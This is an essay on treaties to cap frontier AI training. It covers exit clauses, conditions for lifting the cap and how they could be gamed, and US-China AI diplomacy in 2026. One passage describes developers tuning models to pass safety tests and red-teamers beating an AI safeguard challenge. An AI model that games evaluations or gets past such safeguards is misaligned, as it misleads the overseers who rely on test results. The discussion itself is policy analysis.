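A cap on training runs would be based on a forecast of harm, and the parties would give up the benefits of better AI while it lasted. The forecast may turn out to be too pessimistic, or researchers may find ways to make powerful AI safe. Governments would therefore want to know before they sign what would have to happen for the cap to be raised or lifted.

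People who draft AI treaties have written far more about restrictions than about how to end them. Finke (2026) tries to fill that gap in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study for a July workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. He assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training computation, that some weaker states stay outside, and that no party can switch off another's chips. The main penalty for cheating would be a loss of reputation.

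### How earlier treaties end

Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements, counting the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol as one. None defines when it has achieved its purpose. Each sets how long it lasts, lets parties withdraw, or does both.

| Treaty | Duration | How a party can leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, without giving a reason | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
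| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody |
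| START (1991) | 15 years, with possible extensions of five | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody, and it expired in 2009 |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |

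The clause on extraordinary events lets a state leave the treaty if the state itself decides that such events, related to the treaty's subject, "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. Two governments have invoked the clause.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, arguing that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it, and the treaty ended six months later.

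North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it revived the withdrawal, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Many governments never accepted this. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and kept building more despite UN sanctions.

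North Korea's disputed exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave other states a legal argument against it but little power to stop it. The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is closer to what might happen with AI, because the threat Bush cited came from countries outside the treaty.

### When a treaty has no exit clause

Most treaties have provisions on leaving, according to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012). For those that don't, the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules.

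Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, as the text provides or at any time if all parties consent. If a treaty mentions neither ending nor leaving, Article 56 lets a party leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give at least 12 months' notice.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

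Finke thinks the parties could invoke Article 62 if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking them. That argument seems doubtful, because writers on AI treaties already expect this to happen, so a government would struggle to claim it was unforeseen. The International Court of Justice has also been strict about such claims, and in 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use changed circumstances to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube.

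A party can more easily suspend its duties when another party cheats. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if a serious breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret project to build superintelligence surely would.

### What a good condition would look like

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy, meaning that the danger really has fallen when the condition is met, even if companies have tried to meet it artificially
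- verifiability, meaning that all parties can see whether it has been met
- preservation of sovereignty, meaning that states keep enough freedom to change their minds
- precedent, meaning that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that were less afraid would probably care more about their freedom to leave a treaty.

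In this example, the treaty is in its third year, and a country outside it has bought enough chips to train a model at the cap and has started building a data centre for them. The table gives Finke's grades and adds what each condition would mean for the parties in that situation. He grades expert consensus and measured safety progress together.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | What the parties would do in year three |
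|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Keep the cap unless all of them agree to lift it |
| Fixed term of five years | Low | High | Medium | High | Keep the cap for two more years |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | Decide separately whether to give notice |
| Expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Ask the experts whether the cap still reduces the danger |
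| Measured safety progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Keep the cap until AI systems pass the agreed tests |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Consider raising the cap if AI has done no serious harm |
| Joint global project | Medium | High | Low | Low | Keep the cap until the project exists, and perhaps invite the outsider to join |

Only withdrawal and expert consensus respond directly to the new data centre. The other conditions depend on the date, safety research or past harm, so a treaty that relied on one of them would need a separate plan for outsiders.

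Some of the grades are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but he also notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

### How people could game the conditions

If lifting the cap required unanimous consent, any one party could keep it in place forever. A country whose companies already had the best models might want to do so to stop others from catching up.

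A fixed term would encourage developers to prepare for its end. Companies that expected the cap to lapse after five years could spend the fourth year buying chips and collecting data, then start a very large training run as soon as the cap expired. Finke points out that the parties might need further limits to prevent this, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to press governments not to renew the cap.

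The clause on extraordinary events is the easiest to abuse, because each government decides for itself whether the clause applies. A government that already wanted to leave could use the outsider's data centre as an excuse, though its own companies might have sold the outsider the chips. A treaty could ban such sales and, like Article 62, stop a state from relying on events that its own breach had caused.

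If an expert council decided when to lift the limits, people would fight over who sits on it. Companies employ many of the specialists, and opponents of AI could nominate people whom no evidence would satisfy. Finke suggests asking the experts narrower questions, such as whether the problems on a set list have been solved, as with the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That would leave the experts less room for politics, but somebody would still have to choose the problems.

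If a treaty raised its cap on AI development as measured safety improved, developers would be tempted to build models that do well only on the test. Test results can also mislead when no one is gaming them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that paid testers had spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system designed to block harmful answers, and that none had got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. When the company opened a similar challenge to the public, several people beat the whole test within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

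Finke's other examples of safety progress are further from being usable. One is a mathematical proof that a system can't produce harmful output, which many developers consider out of reach. Another is a full list of the concepts a model uses, detailed enough to explain all its output, but researchers have not agreed on how to tell when such a list is complete.

If lifting the cap required a period without incidents, developers would have a reason to hide them, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one. The AI Risk Repository, a database Finke cites, recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Even if nobody cheated, a few years without incidents among limited models would be weak evidence of how stronger models would behave.

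Making a joint project the condition for lifting the cap could give one country too much power over the others. If China had to take part, for example, it could hold out for better terms or keep the cap in place by staying away. Governments impatient to lift the cap could set up a project that existed mostly on paper. Finke also worries that a successful project might become more powerful than some of the states that founded it.

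### Agreeing on the conditions later

Finke recommends a cap that starts immediately, with the conditions for raising it set later. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose these conditions, and the parties would decide whether to accept them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

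The idea comes from the 1985 ozone convention, which committed governments to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke puts the limits before the research, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The organisation would also see in the early years how the cap affected safety research, which might help it write better conditions.

The weak point of Finke's agreement is deadlock among the parties. The agreement ends after five years unless they act, so a government that wanted to be free of it could reject every proposal and wait. If the cap continued by default, a government that wanted to keep it could do the same. Finke suggests that the consent of some of the parties might be enough, which would make both tactics harder, but the parties without a vote would probably object.

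He would also let any party leave for extraordinary events with four months' notice. He based that period on the outsider in the scenario above. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice on the day building began would be free to respond when the site opened. Most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010 require longer notice, with four months at the 28th percentile.

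The calculation assumes a cap high enough that only a huge data centre could reach it. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand H100 chips could reach in 12 days, and an outsider could probably fit that many chips into an existing building. Under that cap, four months' notice would be too long for a party that wanted to keep its lead. It would also be very short for everyone else if the party that left already had 100,000 chips, because that party could pass the cap within hours of its notice expiring.

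Scher and colleagues care more about that second danger. Their draft treaty has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, during which the departing state must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. This would protect the remaining parties much better if the departing state complied. A state leaving in order to race on AI might refuse, and the others would then have to decide whether to stop it by force.

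Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but it is a poor example because it had a withdrawal clause, which Japan used to end it.

### A year or two, or decades?

Scher and colleagues say the limits might last for decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting the limits are a field of safety research with a record of solving problems over several years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project that other countries can monitor. Governments could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough.

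In the scenario, their draft would call a review conference in the third year, but the parties would keep the cap where it was because of the outsider. They would try to stop the outsider, first with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes on the data centre. The outsider would never have agreed to the treaty, and many lawyers would consider a strike on an unfinished building illegal, because the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

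Others think that much less time would help. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. As a far smaller first step, his company, Anthropic, has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls it wholly inadequate.

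Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than the time this would take, he thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement.

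Nobody can settle this disagreement by choosing a date, because the disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. An optimist might accept the conditions of Scher and colleagues, believing that researchers would soon meet them. But those conditions require a research record covering several years, so even quick success would not lift the cap within the one or two years of Amodei's schedule. A pause that ended automatically after two years would have the opposite problem, because training would resume even if the research had failed.

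Public opinion could keep the limits in place even longer. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public support as well as scientific consensus before anyone builds such a system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports polling in which 64% of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A treaty that required public support would have to specify whose opinion counted, since a majority in one country might be ready years before a majority in another. It would also have to set the poll question, because companies and campaigners could each commission a poll worded to get the answer they wanted.

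## Which states would have to join, and would they?

Any cap on AI development would weaken once a state outside the treaty could exceed it, so the number of states that would have to join depends partly on how high the cap is. At full speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 117 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, and few countries could assemble that many. A cap at that level might hold for some time with only a handful of parties. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose has a far lower cap, which a state could break with a thousand chips. Many countries have that many or could buy them, so the treaty would soon need dozens of parties.

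*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites an estimate that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub.

Taiwan matters to an AI treaty because it produces most of the world's advanced AI chips. But most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could not join a treaty open only to members of the United Nations. The World Trade Organization avoided the question of statehood in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". An AI treaty could do the same if Beijing accepted it.

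The table compares three designs by what their members could do without anyone else.

| Design | What members could do alone | What they could not reach | Main obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement led by the United States and China | Limit nearly all of the largest training runs | Data centres that other countries build later | Each wants to win the race |
| Club that ties market access to safety rules | Require tests and audits of AI products sold to their citizens | Armies, and companies willing to give up those markets | Members rely on foreign models, and Washington could retaliate |
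| Universal treaty through the UN | Ban particular uses and give poorer countries a say | The biggest developers, if the United States and China stayed out | No UN body has a mandate to negotiate a general AI treaty |

### Do the United States and China have an agreement?

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, which agreed to set up an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent hoped it would lead to protocols on dangers such as runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026).

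Xi Jinping visited the White House a few days later. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). These were political promises, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

The U.S.-China incident channel was not working in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials still relied largely on direct contact between senior people. If an American company's AI agents had broken into Chinese hospitals that week, someone in Washington would have had to know whom to call. Neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*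 (2026).

A working phone line is also useless if nobody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The dialogue has done slightly more, since the two sides have met at least once. In November Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The next round was due on 27 November (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026), but neither government appears to have published any results by early December. Abiri (2026) suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to rules, and both governments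 could write such duties into their own laws without inspecting each other.

### What did Trump reject in Shenzhen?

On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said governments had to manage its bad elements carefully.

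Trump's other remarks that week were softer. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. On 20 November he announced that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The only guardrail that officials have described in any detail is the unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions.

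The remarks are compatible if Trump objects mainly to an international authority over American companies and would accept a deal he makes with Xi himself. In that case, he would be most likely to consider a bilateral agreement. He would still be unlikely to accept a limit that threatened the American lead, since he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence).

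Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the reported pledges did not limit what either country may build.

The two governments were also in dispute over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China threatened countermeasures. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a cap on training while Washington was trying to cut off its supply of chips, unless the agreement also dealt with the export controls.

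Trump and Xi expected to meet within days at the December summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The reported subjects of a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders were UN reform, nuclear risks, energy and international courts, but not AI. The American and Chinese militaries were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents between their forces. Progress was slow, partly because officials in Washington disagreed, even though such agreements are much more familiar than ones on AI.

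### Rival groups of states

On 15 November the US State Department announced that ten countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a common approach to protecting AI supply chains. The signatories are the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, they promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs. The declaration builds on Pax Silica, an American initiative from December 2025. The State Department has said that the initiative is not meant to isolate any country.

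China's foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological divisions and "closed, exclusive groupings". China's own proposals are formally open to all countries. In October 2023 Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai.

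These proposals appeal to governments that have no large AI industry and want access to the technology. They also serve China's interests, since an international norm against exclusion would make American export controls harder to defend. Neither proposal would cap training or let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

The American group may also make it harder for other countries to form their own club. India, Japan and South Korea, whose markets such a club would want, have now joined a group in which Washington sets much of the agenda. They could belong to both, but would have to weigh common safety rules against access to American technology.

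### Could the customers set the rules?

More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This is probably the call that Finland and Norway led in September, which began with 22 signatories.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue, in an essay summarised by PYMNTS, that middle powers should not wait for Washington and Beijing. Middle powers are countries with considerable economic or diplomatic weight that cannot dominate world politics alone. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. These countries could let AI companies into their markets only if the companies test their models before release and submit to independent audits.

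Together they have about 2.3 billion people and produce more than a quarter of the world's economic output. A company would lose a lot by leaving, but whether it stayed would also depend on what the club demanded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has sales of $40 billion a year, a quarter of them in the club. It would do better to spend $200 million on tests and audits than to lose $10 billion in sales. If the club also demanded a halt to research that the company expected to earn it $20 billion a year, the company would do better to leave. A club could therefore probably obtain testing and transparency, but would struggle to stop a company from building a more powerful model.

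A company could also stay in the market with a weaker product. In 2024 Meta kept its new models that could process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. If the club's rules covered only the version sold in its market, a company could comply while carrying on as before at its headquarters. Aguirre's proposal after the UN meetings in September would close part of that gap by asking governments to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A rule that applied to the company rather than the product could require it to contain the models it keeps for internal use.

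The US government might treat such a rule as an attack on American business. In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. Rules that treated Chinese and American developers alike would be easier to defend, but the United States might still retaliate.

Middle powers could carry out some of LaForge and Orr's proposals without anyone else's consent. They could pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and report incidents to one another. They could also agree on red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, the next in the series that began at Bletchley Park. These summits have so far produced only non-binding declarations, so even a common position among middle powers would be progress.

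### What has the United Nations set up?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and does not set rules. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In September the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre reports.

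The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for two days a year. According to Camelli and de Mooij, its mandate is to exchange views and evidence, not to negotiate, and it received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Organisers scheduled the first session for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside an existing AI summit, and the second for May 2027.

Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to prepare a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with six annexes. One annex would set out common methods for testing frontier models, and another would help countries get access to chips and data. They compare this with climate and health policy, where they think scattered efforts advanced only after states combined them in one agreement. But the Dialogue isn't allowed to negotiate, so states would have to give it a new mandate or start formal talks elsewhere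 to produce such a text.

The strongest argument for using the UN is fairness. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. If a few states wrote the rules, they could protect their own companies and leave other countries to bear the consequences. Camelli and de Mooij concede that groups such as the G7 can act faster on technical standards. The UN would therefore be better suited to deciding which uses every state forbids and how countries share the benefits than to updating a compute threshold.

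On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Council can bind all UN members under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so in theory it could impose standards without waiting for states to ratify a treaty. In 2004 it used this power to order every state to stop terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, so this approach works only if they already agree.

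### Why states might refuse

Fear of cheating can stop two governments from signing a treaty that both would prefer to a race. Suppose a government values a race at 0, a limit that both sides keep at 10, and keeping the limit while its rival secretly breaks it at −40. If p is the chance that the rival cheats, signing is worth 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p, so the government should sign only if it thinks p is below 20%.

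Inspections discourage cheating and expose it earlier. If early warning cut the loss from 40 to 10, signing would be worth 10 − 20p, and the government could accept up to a 50% chance of cheating. Verification need not be perfect, but it must reveal cheating early enough for the honest side to catch up.

The country in front has more to lose by signing. If the United States valued its lead in an open race at 5 instead of 0, it would sign under the original numbers only if p were below 10%. American officials value that lead highly. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). China worries that a limit agreed now would keep it in second place.

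The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections, but that offer may lose value as China builds its own supply of chips. Bessent says this is why Chinese companies are ordering few of the H200 chips they can still buy, although he thinks China is many years behind.

Shared rules would also have practical benefits. Camelli and de Mooij warn that diverging national rules raise costs and create loopholes. If ten countries each required their own $20 million test of a model, a developer would spend $200 million on evidence that one shared test might provide.

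AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma that extends across borders and discourages any one of them from slowing down alone. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Bessent has suggested that the laboratories do not need a treaty because they can slow down whenever they like, but being free to slow down does not remove the dilemma.

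### Is a binding treaty out of reach?

Sceptics can point to three years of talks on AI safety. On 10 November, AI100, a long-running Stanford University project that reviews the state of AI, published its first report in five years, which found that international consultations had brought no progress and that the resulting declarations had no legal force, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). The report blames the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and offers little hope that they would keep to any rules. "No progress" seems too strong now that the two governments have begun to talk, but neither has accepted a legal duty to the other.

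American politics adds another obstacle. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (VOA). But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so it would need support from both parties even under a different president. A president can also join an international agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement in 2016, but the next president can leave it just as easily, as Trump did.

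Governments sometimes change their minds quickly after a shock. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986 only after monitors in Sweden had detected radiation. Five months after the accident, states adopted a convention that obliges its parties to warn others of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it immediately, and it entered into force that October. The convention is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel.

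The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a similar effect. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in June 1963 and signed a treaty that August banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to join, and China tested its first bomb the next year. The two leading powers had acted quickly, but they could not stop states outside the treaty from testing.

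Other shocks have led to slower results. States adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 began to spread, and the United States had already left the talks. Even then, governments could not sign the agreement until they had settled an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs.

The Hugging Face attack is the nearest thing to such a shock in AI, and its effect has been mixed. Within three months the United States and China had opened a dialogue, and Trump moved from reluctance about new guardrails in September to "joint guardrails" in November. But Bessent argues that Chinese models are behind current AI attacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

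Whether a worse incident would help a treaty probably depends on who seemed to have caused it. An accident that frightened both governments would give each a reason to want warnings and limits, but if one government blamed the other for an attack, it might spend more on AI instead. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so highly in global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

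Preparation could also help. Diplomats had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. Governments could build on that work after those shocks. For AI, the United States and China could start by agreeing on which incidents they must report and how quickly, before the channel is ready.
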